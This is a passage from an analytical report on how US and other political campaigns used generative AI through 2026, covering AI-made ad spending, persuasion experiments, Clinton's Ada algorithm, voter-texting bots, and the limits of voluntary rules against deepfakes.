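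The total could also overstate the use of AI. It includes the full cost of airing any advertisement with even a few seconds of AI footage, and campaigns would have spent most of that money on airtime anyway. Part of the growth comes from better detection, because the coders had only just begun their work in May. The group described its tracking that month as a new line of analysis, so it may not have searched as thoroughly in 2024.

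After the election, Deck (2026) summarised an article from the journalism organisation Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The article put the final total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Deck does not say who compiled the figure, so it may not be exactly comparable with Wesleyan's earlier ones.

Political advertising for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so even $187 million for known AI-made advertisements was less than 3 per cent of the total. Spending on them had grown very fast from almost nothing, but most advertisers either did without AI or used it in ways nobody noticed.

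### Saving labour

AI can be worth buying even if it never wins a vote. For example, a $20 monthly subscription would pay for itself by saving half an hour a month of staff time that costs $40 an hour. Most consultants' firms were paying for AI by March 2026, usually through individual subscriptions, and only 13 per cent of the consultants listed the cost of the tools as a problem.

Savings also differ from votes in that both sides can keep them. In the two-campaign game, each campaign's gain from the texting bot cancelled the other's. If AI saves each campaign ten hours of drafting, both can do the same work with fewer staff. If they instead spend those hours attacking each other, much of the benefit cancels out. A consultant on a flat fee can keep the saving without the candidate gaining anything.

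Experiments outside politics suggest that AI saves time on writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and evaluators rated their work 18 per cent better. Campaigns in 2026 had far more capable models.

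People's own estimates of the time they save are less trustworthy. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers do 246 programming tasks, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Those models are also out of date, so the study is a poor guide to how well today's would do. But it shows that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool is helping them, which is a reason for caution about the consultants' ratings.

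For advertisements, the main savings are in production. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, points out that campaigns work to tight deadlines set by the election calendar. AI lets them answer an attack without arranging a shoot. It also lets them make scenes they could hardly film. Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, describes an advertisement from the Ohio Senate race that showed a lifelike imitation of the Democrat Sherrod Brown as an unwelcome party guest, stabbing at a half-finished cake. Shuham writes that AI lets campaigns make such advertisements "quickly and inexpensively".

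How much the lower production cost matters depends on how much the campaign will spend on airtime. Suppose filming an advertisement costs $20,000 and making a similar one with AI costs $2,000.

| | Small local race | Average in the October count |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of showing it | $5,000 | about $623,000 |
| Total if filmed | $25,000 | about $643,000 |
| Total if made with AI | $7,000 | about $625,000 |
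| Persuasiveness the AI version needs, relative to the filmed one | 28% | about 97% |

The local candidate gets more persuasion per dollar from the AI version even if it is only a third as persuasive. For a campaign spending $623,000 on airtime, the AI version loses its cost advantage if it is about 3 per cent less persuasive. A Senate campaign should therefore care far more about whether the advertisement works than about what it cost to make. Yet AI-made advertisements appeared in some of the most expensive races of 2026, including the Texas Senate race. Low production costs can't be the main reason campaigns used them in those races, although speed might be.

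Some evidence suggests that AI-made advertisements do worse. A study covered by Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, found that consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. Preference is a poor guide to persuasion, since a voter can dislike an attack advertisement and still think less of its target. But if even a small part of that preference carried over to votes, the lost votes would outweigh the savings from using AI in a large race.

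### The case that AI has had little effect on elections

Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and argued that generative AI's influence on election results had been overestimated and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed it. Many people had expected the technology to distort elections around the world in 2024. An excerpt from the paper, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, gives several reasons: persuading large numbers of people is hard, reaching the right audience is hard, and AI-driven microtargeting has done little to help.

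Politicians with large audiences also have little need for deepfakes, because they can spread a message through speeches, interviews and posts. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* gives the example of Donald Trump, who used all three to repeat the false claim that immigrants were entering the United States illegally to vote. By October 2024, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

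The 2024 election was a weak test of AI-made advertising, though, because campaigns had bought very little of it. The 2026 midterms were a better test. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reviewed the results and agreed with the sceptics. James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents deepfaked most, won the Texas Senate race. His opponent, Ken Paxton, had run an ad in which an AI-made Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech that the real Talarico had never given.

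Talarico's victory doesn't prove that the advertisement failed. He might have won by more without it, and Republicans, who paid for most of the AI-made advertisements, lost races across the country for many reasons. The advertisement may even have helped him, since he responded by accusing his opponents of lying. Only a randomized test, like the one Rick Perry's campaign allowed in 2006, could have shown what effect it had.

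### What the newer experiments found

Experiments published since the 2024 election have found larger effects than the sceptics' argument might suggest, mainly when people talk with an AI model. Written messages have had more modest effects. In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Hui Bai and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 4,829 people, covering topics such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. The AI's messages changed attitudes about as much as those written by ordinary people. This is a reason to let AI write the first draft, but it doesn't suggest that the draft will win extra votes.

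Conversations with AI models were more persuasive. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

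In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a model persuasive in three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models more persuasive by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue did so by up to 27 per cent. Personalising the message had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a campaign that chose a model by its persuasion scores could easily end up with a less accurate one.

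These experiments are evidence against the sceptics' claim that AI can't change many minds, at least among people who will sit through a conversation. They are much weaker evidence against the point about reaching an audience, because the researchers recruited people who had agreed to take part. Few voters agree to talk politics with a campaign's software. When Convos texted more than a million people in Wisconsin, about one in a hundred entered a conversation. If the conversations had changed the votes of 3 per cent of those who did, the campaign would have gained about 300 votes from a million texts. At three cents a text, each vote would have cost $100.

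*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes into account how hard it is to reach voters. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen or used them. The researchers then simulated the cost of getting voters' attention and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. But they found traditional methods much easier to use on a large scale. By these figures, chatbots are a reasonable purchase for a campaign, although the advantage depends on assumptions about how many people will talk to one.

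### Benefit or fear?

The measured benefits of AI best explain why campaigns use it for drafting, summarising and research. Nobody has run Noy and Zhang's experiment inside a campaign, but the tasks are similar, the tools are cheap and the person using them can usually see when the result is bad. Adoption for these tasks depends on quality, because if the tools got much worse, consultants would probably notice within days and go back to doing the work themselves.

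The low use of AI for voter targeting also fits the evidence, since experiments have found little gain from tailoring messages with language models. But the reason may simply be that campaigns already have other software for choosing whom to contact.

The spread of AI-made video advertisements is harder to explain by their results. Campaigns spent $137 million on them before any election had tested them on that scale, and the savings were trivial in the larger races. This looks like the first pattern that would support the claim about competitive pressure, in which adoption comes before evaluation. However, Democrats paid for only 12 per cent of the advertisements in the October count. If campaigns were acting mainly out of fear of a better-equipped opponent, Democrats should have responded to the Republicans' spending by spending more themselves. Republican campaigns may have been copying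 one another, or they may have thought the advertisements worked.

Fear of falling behind probably affects what professionals say about the next election more than what they use today. More than half of the consultants in the AAPC survey expected to use AI significantly more in the 2026 midterms than they had in 2024, and most of the smaller group of 68 thought they would soon be unable to compete without it. After their defeats, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had much left to try. Their willingness to keep trying could be a sensible response to a new tool or the start of a habit that persists despite poor results. Campaigns can already test an advertisement on a few thousand people before they pay to show it, so continuing to buy AI-made advertisements in 2028 without testing them would be stronger evidence of such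 a habit.

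## How much have campaigns let software decide?

Campaigns have let software guide large budgets and talk to thousands of voters, but they have usually kept the power to overrule it. In 2016 Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign took strategic advice from an algorithm called Ada. By 2026 some campaigns were letting AI answer voters' questions without anyone reading the answers first. A few politicians elsewhere have promised to let an AI make their decisions in office.

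### Ada's role in the Clinton campaign

Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign used an algorithm called Ada, which reportedly ran 400,000 simulations a day of the race against Donald Trump. The Washington Examiner's *Hillary Clinton Let a Computer Run Her Campaign* (2016) quotes a Washington Post account of how Ada influenced virtually every strategic decision her aides made. It helped them choose where to send Clinton and her best-known supporters, where to open county offices, where to buy television advertising and when they could safely go without it. The campaign had planned to reveal Ada after winning, but after the loss her aides had a reason to blame it, so the accounts may overstate its role.

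Outsiders still don't know how Ada weighed its data or how often aides overruled it. Roff, Winterton and Bliss, of Arizona State University, blamed faulty assumptions about voters but admitted they knew little about the algorithm. Gary Smith, a critic of big data, writes in Oxford University Press' *How Trump beat Ada’s big data* that Ada determined virtually every dollar of the television budget and that the campaign ignored experienced media advisers. He does not say how he knows this. People, for their own reasons, also made some of the choices that look worst in hindsight. The campaign ordered union volunteers bound for Michigan to stay in Iowa, hoping to fool Trump into competing in Iowa, according to Outside the Beltway's *Why Did Clinton Lose The Election?*

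Clinton's defeat does not show that Ada gave bad advice. Critics point mainly to Michigan and Wisconsin, where her campaign bought few local advertisements until the last two weeks. Winning both would have raised her from 232 electoral votes to 258, still short of the 270 she needed. Adding Pennsylvania would have made up the difference. Charlie Cook reports in *How Analytical Models Failed Clinton* that her campaign and its allies spent $42 million on television there, but she lost the state by less than a point.

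More visits might not have helped either. Devine (2018) found in *What if Hillary Clinton Had Gone to Wisconsin?* that Trump's own visits did not directly win him any of these three states. Devine later told Wisconsin Public Radio that he saw little evidence that campaign visits moved votes between 2008 and 2020.

The forecasts are easier to fault than the advice. On the morning of the election, the campaign's models still projected that Clinton would win Michigan by five points. She lost the state by 0.2 points, so the models missed by 5.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the average of public polls. But a campaign without Ada would have seen those polls, which also had Clinton ahead, and might well have made the same choices.

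### Were the polls to blame?

Ada may have worked as designed and received bad data. Fortune (2016) reports that staff fed it "a raft of polling numbers, public and private". Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, found two main faults in that year's state polls. Many pollsters interviewed too many college graduates, who leaned towards Clinton, and did not adjust for it. Many voters also decided after the pollsters had finished. About 13 per cent of Wisconsin's voters decided in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. If they had split evenly, the margin would have shifted by almost four points towards Clinton, who lost the state by 0.8.

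Bad polling therefore explains much of the error, but the campaign had chosen not to collect some of the data. Cook writes that it trusted its models so much that it ran no tracking polls in several states during the last month. Stanley Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, complains in ZNetwork's *Shattered* that it ran no state polls in the final three weeks and relied mainly on models updated by a daily automated poll. So the data was bad partly because the campaign trusted its software too much. Cook is certain that tracking polls would have caught Clinton's falling support, but all 32 public polls in Wisconsin from mid-August onwards had her ahead, so tracking polls might have missed it too.

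Running more simulations could not have corrected the polls. Nautilus gives the example of a state where Clinton leads by about 3.5 points and a model puts her chance of winning at 99 per cent. If the polls all overstate her lead by 2 points, her chance falls to 84 per cent. If they overstate it by 4 points, her chance falls to 37 per cent. With 400,000 simulations, a campaign could calculate the 99 per cent figure to within a few hundredths of a point, but every simulation would start from the same faulty polls.

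The people relying on Ada would have found this error hard to see, because nearly everything they could compare it with also favoured Clinton. Public forecasts gave her a chance of between 71 and more than 99 per cent, news stories described early voting as favourable to her, and even the Republicans' models predicted that she would win. Organisers in Michigan did warn headquarters, but their warnings rested on impressions, against a projected five-point lead. Only a few top advisers could use Ada, which the campaign kept offline to protect it from hackers. Roff and colleagues argue that this secrecy also shielded its results from criticism.

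Trump's campaign also used software heavily, but for a task with much faster feedback. According to Axios' *How Trump's data operation helped him win*, it tested 40,000 to 50,000 automated combinations of Facebook advertisements a day, and staff could eventually see whether one worked after spending $20 to $50 on it. An advertisement that attracts an audience on Facebook may not win votes, but staff could drop a weak one almost at once, whereas Clinton's aides could fully check Ada's forecast only on election night.

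### Bots that answer voters

The texting services of 2026 leave less to human judgement within each conversation. The bots are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and can hold thousands of conversations in a day. CBS News reports that they get the campaign's material and instructions on how to engage voters. Convos, the company whose bot texted voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, told Campaigns & Elections that its system stops when a voter opts out, and that the company encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the opening text.

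Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the sponsor, a committee called Defend Our Courts, aimed the texts at voters it had identified as undecided. The bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. Tom Carroll, Convos' chief executive, said the bot differed from ordinary chatbots because it used only data from Defend Our Courts.

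Limiting a bot to approved material should prevent some errors. In 2024 the consultant Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for, and he told Deseret News that it recommended a candidate because of a Trump endorsement the candidate did not have. The limit makes this mistake less likely, but the bot can still misread a question or combine two true facts into a false answer, and it will repeat any errors in the material.

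An earlier system was harder for outsiders to assess. Ashley, an AI phone caller that a Pennsylvania candidate used in the 2024 election cycle, could speak more than 20 languages. Its makers told iNFOnews that it combined over 20 AI models, but declined to say what data they had trained them on.

The companies mostly report how much voters talk to their bots. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those engage for ten or more texts. These figures, like the 1 per cent response in Wisconsin, measure how many people reply, not whether the bots answer accurately or affect votes.

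Wisconsin Public Radio reported no false answers from the Convos bot, but errors in private conversations rarely become public. It also reported that a year earlier, postcards supporting another liberal candidate for the court gave some voters an election date ten days too late. Photographs of the postcards appeared on Reddit, but if a bot gives one voter the wrong date, that voter may have no reason to doubt it and nobody else will see it.

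Staff could have approved the Wisconsin bot's answers before they were sent, at a moderate cost. If each of the 10,000 conversations contained six answers and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, the work would take 500 hours, or about three weeks for four full-time staff. At $20 an hour it would cost $10,000, compared with $33,000 to send 1.1 million texts at three cents each. Voters would have had to wait longer for replies, particularly at night. Reading a random sample of conversations afterwards would cost less. If one conversation in 50 contained a serious error, a sample of 200 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

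### Who answers for a false statement?

Carroll's view is that "If AI answers a voter, the campaign owns that answer." In Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, he proposes that bots use only approved material and verified public information, keep records that staff can review, and pass sensitive or unexpected questions to a person. Campaigns might not follow these proposals.

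In Wisconsin, Convos' customer was an outside committee, not Taylor's campaign. A spokesperson for Taylor told Wisconsin Public Radio that the campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race". If the bot had misled a voter about Taylor's record, the voter would therefore have had to complain to the committee rather than to the candidate on the ballot.

Some people in the business think it is too risky to let a bot speak for a candidate. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressives, told NPR that the danger of false information outweighs the benefits, and that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things". Some campaigns accept the risk but keep quiet about using bots. Santalucia said clients want to protect their methods and are unsure how the public will react. By July 2026 Convos had signed up about 50 campaigns, half its goal for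 the year, compared with ten the year before.

### AI agents inside consulting firms

Few consultants were regularly using AI agents in early 2026. In AAPC's March survey, 13 per cent actively used them and another 26 per cent had experimented with them. A further 40 per cent had heard of agents but not used them, and 18 per cent were unfamiliar with them. About half of the consultants at firms with more than 25 employees had at least tried an agent, compared with a third at firms with five or fewer.

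These figures don't show how much the consultants let agents decide. The survey gave browsing the web and managing files as examples of what agents do, so it counts a consultant whose agent sorts invoices the same as one whose agent picks target voters. Some firms are more ambitious. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* describes how Push Digital Group, which works for Republicans, uses AI to create hundreds of versions of an ad automatically and to help with strategy and targeting.

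### Politicians who promised to let an AI decide

Several candidates have let AI speak for them. Jackson and Harper (2025), in *Promise and Peril*, describe chatbot versions of three unsuccessful candidates for president in the 2024 election: Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, though Kennedy's returned with a model from another provider. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that three candidates for Pennsylvania's state House used AI in 2024 to answer a voter guide and "help describe their policy views". They delegated a political decision if they accepted whatever positions the software proposed, but they may have used it only to tidy their prose.

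When Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, he promised that a chatbot called VIC would make the city's decisions and that he would carry them out. OpenAI, whose model he used, cut off the bot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, and Miller won about 3 per cent of the vote. In Britain the same year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament with an avatar called AI Steve. He planned to use it to gather voters' views, but a panel of local people, not the AI, would decide how he should vote. He won 179 votes.

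Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, was already in office when he named an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025. He said it would take over decisions on public contracts to keep corruption out of them. The decree appointing his government made Rama responsible for Diella, so he kept the formal authority.

### What campaigns keep for people

Even campaigns that use texting bots usually have a person write the opening text, choose who receives it and supply the source material. Reliability doesn't explain this division well. A two-sentence opening text is easy for AI to write and for staff to check, while answers to unpredictable questions are much harder to write and check. If campaigns gave AI the tasks it does most reliably, they would have it write the opening text and have staff answer the questions.

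Labour costs explain the pattern better. A person can write one opening text in a few minutes, but answering 10,000 voters takes hundreds of hours. Fear of blame probably matters too, because a mistake in the opening text would reach a million people and perhaps a reporter. Habit is harder to test. About a quarter of the consultants in the AAPC survey listed AI replacing human judgement among their top three concerns, compared with 60 per cent or more who listed deepfakes or misinformation.

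If blame matters most in deciding how much to delegate, outside groups should delegate more to AI than candidates do, because they have no candidate of their own to embarrass. Defend Our Courts fits that prediction, but the case of Ace Parsi, the AI-averse candidate in West Virginia, does not, because his own campaign used the bots.

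## Which norms and voluntary rules held campaigns back?

Campaigns have held back from AI mainly where they expected their own voters to object, while written rules without real penalties seem to have done little. The 2026 US midterms come close to a natural experiment, because both parties could buy the same tools but used them very differently. Rogelberg reports that by October, Republican sponsors accounted for 81 per cent of the AI-made advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified and 88 per cent of the spending on them. The project's earlier counts suggest that the gap widened as the election approached.

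| Count | Advertisements found | From Republican sponsors | From Democratic sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | 70% | 18% |
| September 2026 | 164 | 80% | 11% |
| October 2026 | 220 | 81% | 12% |

After the election, Deck put the Republican share at 90 per cent. Republicans spent more on advertising in general, but not by enough to explain that share. In the two weeks to 11 October, they accounted for 58 per cent of the two parties' spending on Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

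Some Democrats also used AI. Based on the percentages, the number of identified AI-made advertisements from Democrats rose from about six in May to about 26 in October, while the Republican number rose from about 23 to about 178. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat, used AI to some extent in the Texas Senate primary, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

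### Why Democrats held back

Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and about how their party's base will react. He thinks Republican voters are more likely to accept AI-made advertisements because Donald Trump and other party leaders support the industry. A May 2026 survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) fits his view, though Republicans also leaned negative. It found that 42 per cent of Democrats called AI mostly bad and 14 per cent mostly good, compared with 27 and 22 per cent of Republicans.

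Democrats' slower uptake of AI explains only a little of the gap in AI-made advertisements. In AAPC's March 2026 survey, 49 per cent of Democratic consultants used AI daily, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans. The Republican figure had been 44 per cent a year earlier, so Democrats were roughly a year behind in everyday use, yet Republicans had nearly seven times as many AI-made advertisements. Axios reports that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, but those worries apply to office work at least as much as to advertisements.

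Democrats also saw an advantage in holding back. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that they were shunning AI-made advertisements and using the Republicans' AI advertisements to argue that the party couldn't be trusted. In the Texas Senate race, James Talarico walked past televisions playing deepfakes of himself in one advertisement and said that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another advertisement carried the label "Made by humans, not AI", according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). A candidate who argues that AI advertisements show an opponent can't be trusted has a strong reason not to get caught using a deepfake.

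*Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) describes a $4 million campaign by a Democratic group that attacked Republicans in four swing districts for voting to block state regulation of AI. The group's own polls gave Democrats an advantage of seven to ten points on which party voters trusted to hold AI executives accountable. A party running on that issue would look foolish if it also ran a lot of AI-made attack ads.

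We therefore can't easily tell how much of the Democrats' restraint came from a norm, meaning a shared sense that deepfakes are wrong, and how much came from self-interest. A base that dislikes AI makes failure more damaging, which raises the break-even reliability, so Democrats could have reached the same decision without any ethical objection. Both sides used AI widely in the Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district, where they were appealing to the same party's voters. One advertisement showed a deepfake of the Republican congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen. This is only one race, but it is what we would expect if campaigns were responding to their voters.

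Norms can also weaken when a prominent figure ignores them. Jackson and Harper's study of the 2024 election found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared the media and public response. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports signs that this was changing by June 2026. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images was "a really normalizing force". When Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, had to defend a deepfake of his Democratic opponent, he said his team was "doing it just like the White House".

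### What restraint may have cost

Democrats won both houses of Congress, so voters did not visibly punish them for holding back, but a good year for a party can hide a small loss of votes. Suppose refusing to use AI cut a Democrat's winning margin from 4 points to 3.5. The candidate would still win, and nobody would notice the difference. A loss of that size would change the result only in seats that Democrats lost by less than half a point, and people would have many other explanations for those defeats.

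Democrats probably gave up little by avoiding AI-made advertisements, because they spent the money on ordinary ones instead. If an ordinary advertisement moves voters by 0.8 points and an AI-made one moves them by 0.9, a campaign that refuses AI gives up only 0.1 points. Restraint is much easier when an older method does nearly the same job. A campaign would give up more by refusing a texting bot, because it would have to pay people to write the replies.

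The Democrats' behaviour still counts against the claim that competitive pressure spreads AI whatever its reliability, but it is weaker evidence about how a party would behave if its rival had a tool that clearly won votes. AI-made advertisements appeared effective to some strategists, according to The Express Tribune (2026), but nobody had shown that they worked better than ordinary ones.

### Did consultants' ethics change as they used AI more?

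AAPC asked its members in both 2025 and 2026 about hypothetical uses of AI. One was a realistic recording of a candidate reading a quote they had given only to a print publication. Another was a set of testimonials, with AI-made text and faces, from fictional voters presented as typical supporters.

| Share of consultants who called the use unethical | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of a printed quote, disclosed | 46% | 40% |
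| Audio of a printed quote, not disclosed | 84% | 76% |
| Fictional testimonials, disclosed | 73% | 69% |
| Fictional testimonials, not disclosed | 96% | 91% |

All four figures fell, but the evidence of a real change is thin. The figure for undisclosed audio fell by 8 points and the figure for undisclosed testimonials fell by 5, but with about 200 people in each survey, chance alone could produce changes of nearly 8 and nearly 5 points. If AAPC put each version of a question to only half of its respondents, those margins would grow to about 11 and 7 points, and chance could explain both falls. The four falls are also not independent evidence, since the answers came from the same two groups of people. AAPC concludes that growing adoption has not changed members' views on what is ethical.

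Heavier use may still make people more tolerant. In 2026, 70 per cent of daily users called the undisclosed audio unethical, compared with 84 per cent of everyone else. If consultants who became daily users adopted the views of daily users, the growth in daily use since 2025 would account for about 3 of the 8 points. But daily users may be more tolerant only because people who see less wrong with AI are more willing to use it.

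The two parties' consultants disagreed less about ethics than their advertising would suggest. Among Democrats, 81 per cent considered the undisclosed audio unethical, as did 68 per cent of Republicans. Most Republican consultants disapproved of at least one form of undisclosed imitation in a year when their party bought most of the AI-made advertisements. But a minority of consultants can make many advertisements, and some who disapprove may still do the work when a client asks. One Democratic consultant told AAPC that without real consequences for deepfakes, an unfair advantage would go to "whichever side is the most ruthless in making stuff up".

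### What happens when someone breaks a voluntary rule?

In the two-campaign game, each campaign gained 0.3 units by buying the bot, so a promise not to buy it would hold only if the average penalty for breaking it were more than 0.3 units. If rivals and reporters noticed half of all breaches, the penalty for each breach they noticed would have to be more than 0.6 units. Voluntary rules on AI in campaigns have rarely come with penalties that would hurt a campaign before polling day.

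In May 2023, the board of the consultants' association, the AAPC, unanimously condemned deceptive generative AI, including deepfakes, as inconsistent with its code of ethics. Anyone can see a deepfake in a broadcast advertisement, but it is not always clear which firm made it. The most the association can do is expel a member, and consultants can work without belonging to it. An AAPC member who had judged the association's annual awards, the Pollies, reported in the 2026 survey that some entries used generative AI to create falsified video of opponents. That firms submitted such work to the AAPC suggests they did not fear its code. The condemnation also did not prevent deepfakes in the Texas Senate race.

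Pledges between parties come closer to the binding agreement that would help both players in a prisoner's dilemma. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, most of the main parties signed a fairness agreement that included promises on deepfakes and labelling AI-made content. Rivals and journalists could watch for public breaches, but the only likely penalty was embarrassment. The far-right AfD, which finished second, did not sign and used AI-made images freely. The pledge therefore covered rivals who already largely trusted one another and left out the party most of them feared. Even if every signatory kept its word, we would learn little about how well such a pledge would hold between the two leading candidates in a close race.

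The code of conduct for the 2024 European Parliament election had wider support. European political parties signed it that April, promising to label content they made with AI and not to spread deceptive AI-made content. The research group AI Forensics later found dozens of unlabelled AI-made images in the campaigns of French parties. Finding these breaches took researchers time, and the code imposed no fines. The European parties that signed it also had limited power over the national parties that ran the campaigns.

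AI companies can enforce a rule much faster, because they can cut off a customer. A political committee supporting Dean Phillips for the Democratic presidential nomination released a chatbot of him. After press coverage in January 2024, OpenAI suspended the company that had built the bot for violating its ban on political campaigning, days before the New Hampshire primary. The committee lost the bot at once, a heavier penalty than any code of conduct had imposed. Delany, in *AI is Not an ‘I Win’ Button*, counts the bot among the novelties that campaigns use to get into the news, so losing it may have done Phillips little harm.

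Phillips was far behind Joe Biden, so that case did not test the ban in a close race. The ban's effect also depended on other suppliers adopting it too, as the return of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s chatbot showed. An AI company can easily spot a bot that advertises a candidate's name, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a consultant asking for a short speech about taxes is working for a campaign. In the 2026 AAPC survey, 74 per cent of consultants used ChatGPT.

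Platforms such as Google and Meta have required election advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made content since late 2023 and early 2024. They can reject an ad, but they rely heavily on advertisers to report their own use of AI. The Express Tribune reports that Meta and X label some AI-made content but have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users.

A campaign can also follow a labelling rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud. The posts were real, but he had never recorded himself reading them. The video carried a faint disclosure in small type in the bottom right corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told KEYT he hadn't noticed it when he first watched the video.

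Labels also seem to have become rarer as the election approached. About 51 of the 164 advertisements in the September count had an AI disclaimer, compared with about 59 of the 220 in October. This implies that only about one in seven of the 56 additional advertisements had one, compared with nearly one in three before. Some of the additions may have been older advertisements that the researchers had missed, and unlabelled ones take longer to find. The decline may therefore not be real, but labelling did not become more common when the races were at their closest.

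### How voters react when they learn that a campaign used AI

Voters overwhelmingly tell pollsters they disapprove of deepfakes. In an AAPC Foundation survey that Greenwood reports, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Even an AI voice imitating the campaign's own candidate was unacceptable to 84 per cent.

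A party doesn't necessarily lose support when survey respondents disapprove of how it uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. In the first, 68 per cent said that using deepfakes to attack an opponent violated norms, but 55 per cent said the same about using AI for writing and 53 per cent about transcription. People who object to AI transcription are expressing a general dislike of AI, and few of them are likely to change their vote over it.

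The third study, by Jungherr and colleagues, tested directly whether people rate a party lower when its candidates use AI deceptively. They recruited 4,451 people, split about equally between Democrats, Republicans and independents. They told some that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively, told others that Republican candidates had, and told a control group nothing. Supporters of the accused party recognised that it had broken a norm but rated it no lower than the control group did. Independents didn't lower their ratings either.

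Parties may therefore benefit from a deepfake while the harm falls on others. In the second study, 38 per cent of people who had read about deceptive uses wanted an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI, compared with 29 per cent of the control group. An individual campaign has little reason to care about this added support for a halt.

These experiments don't rule out a backlash in a real race. Participants read a short description once, in the spring and summer of 2024, and rated parties instead of named candidates. Talarico had weeks of advertising to tell Texans that particular videos of him were fake, and an opponent's repeated accusations may do more damage than a paragraph in a survey.

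Without a penalty for silence, a norm of disclosing AI use puts the campaigns that follow it at a disadvantage. The AAPC Foundation ran an experiment in which it added AI disclaimers to several videos, some real and some fake. FiftyPlusOne reports that the disclaimers made viewers pay closer attention but trust the content less, and takes this as a sign that AI-made advertisements may backfire. Since the researchers put disclaimers on real videos too, the experiment is better evidence about disclaimers than about AI. A campaign that clearly discloses its use of AI should expect a less persuasive advertisement, and it could avoid that loss by saying nothing, unless someone exposed it.

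### Fewer deepfakes, but not much less AI

The Democrats' restraint stopped many attack videos but doesn't seem to have extended to ordinary text and images. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected material from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. AI detectors flagged 7.6 per cent of the text samples and 6.1 per cent of the images. The researchers then scored each campaign from 0, for no detectable AI, to 1, for nothing but AI.

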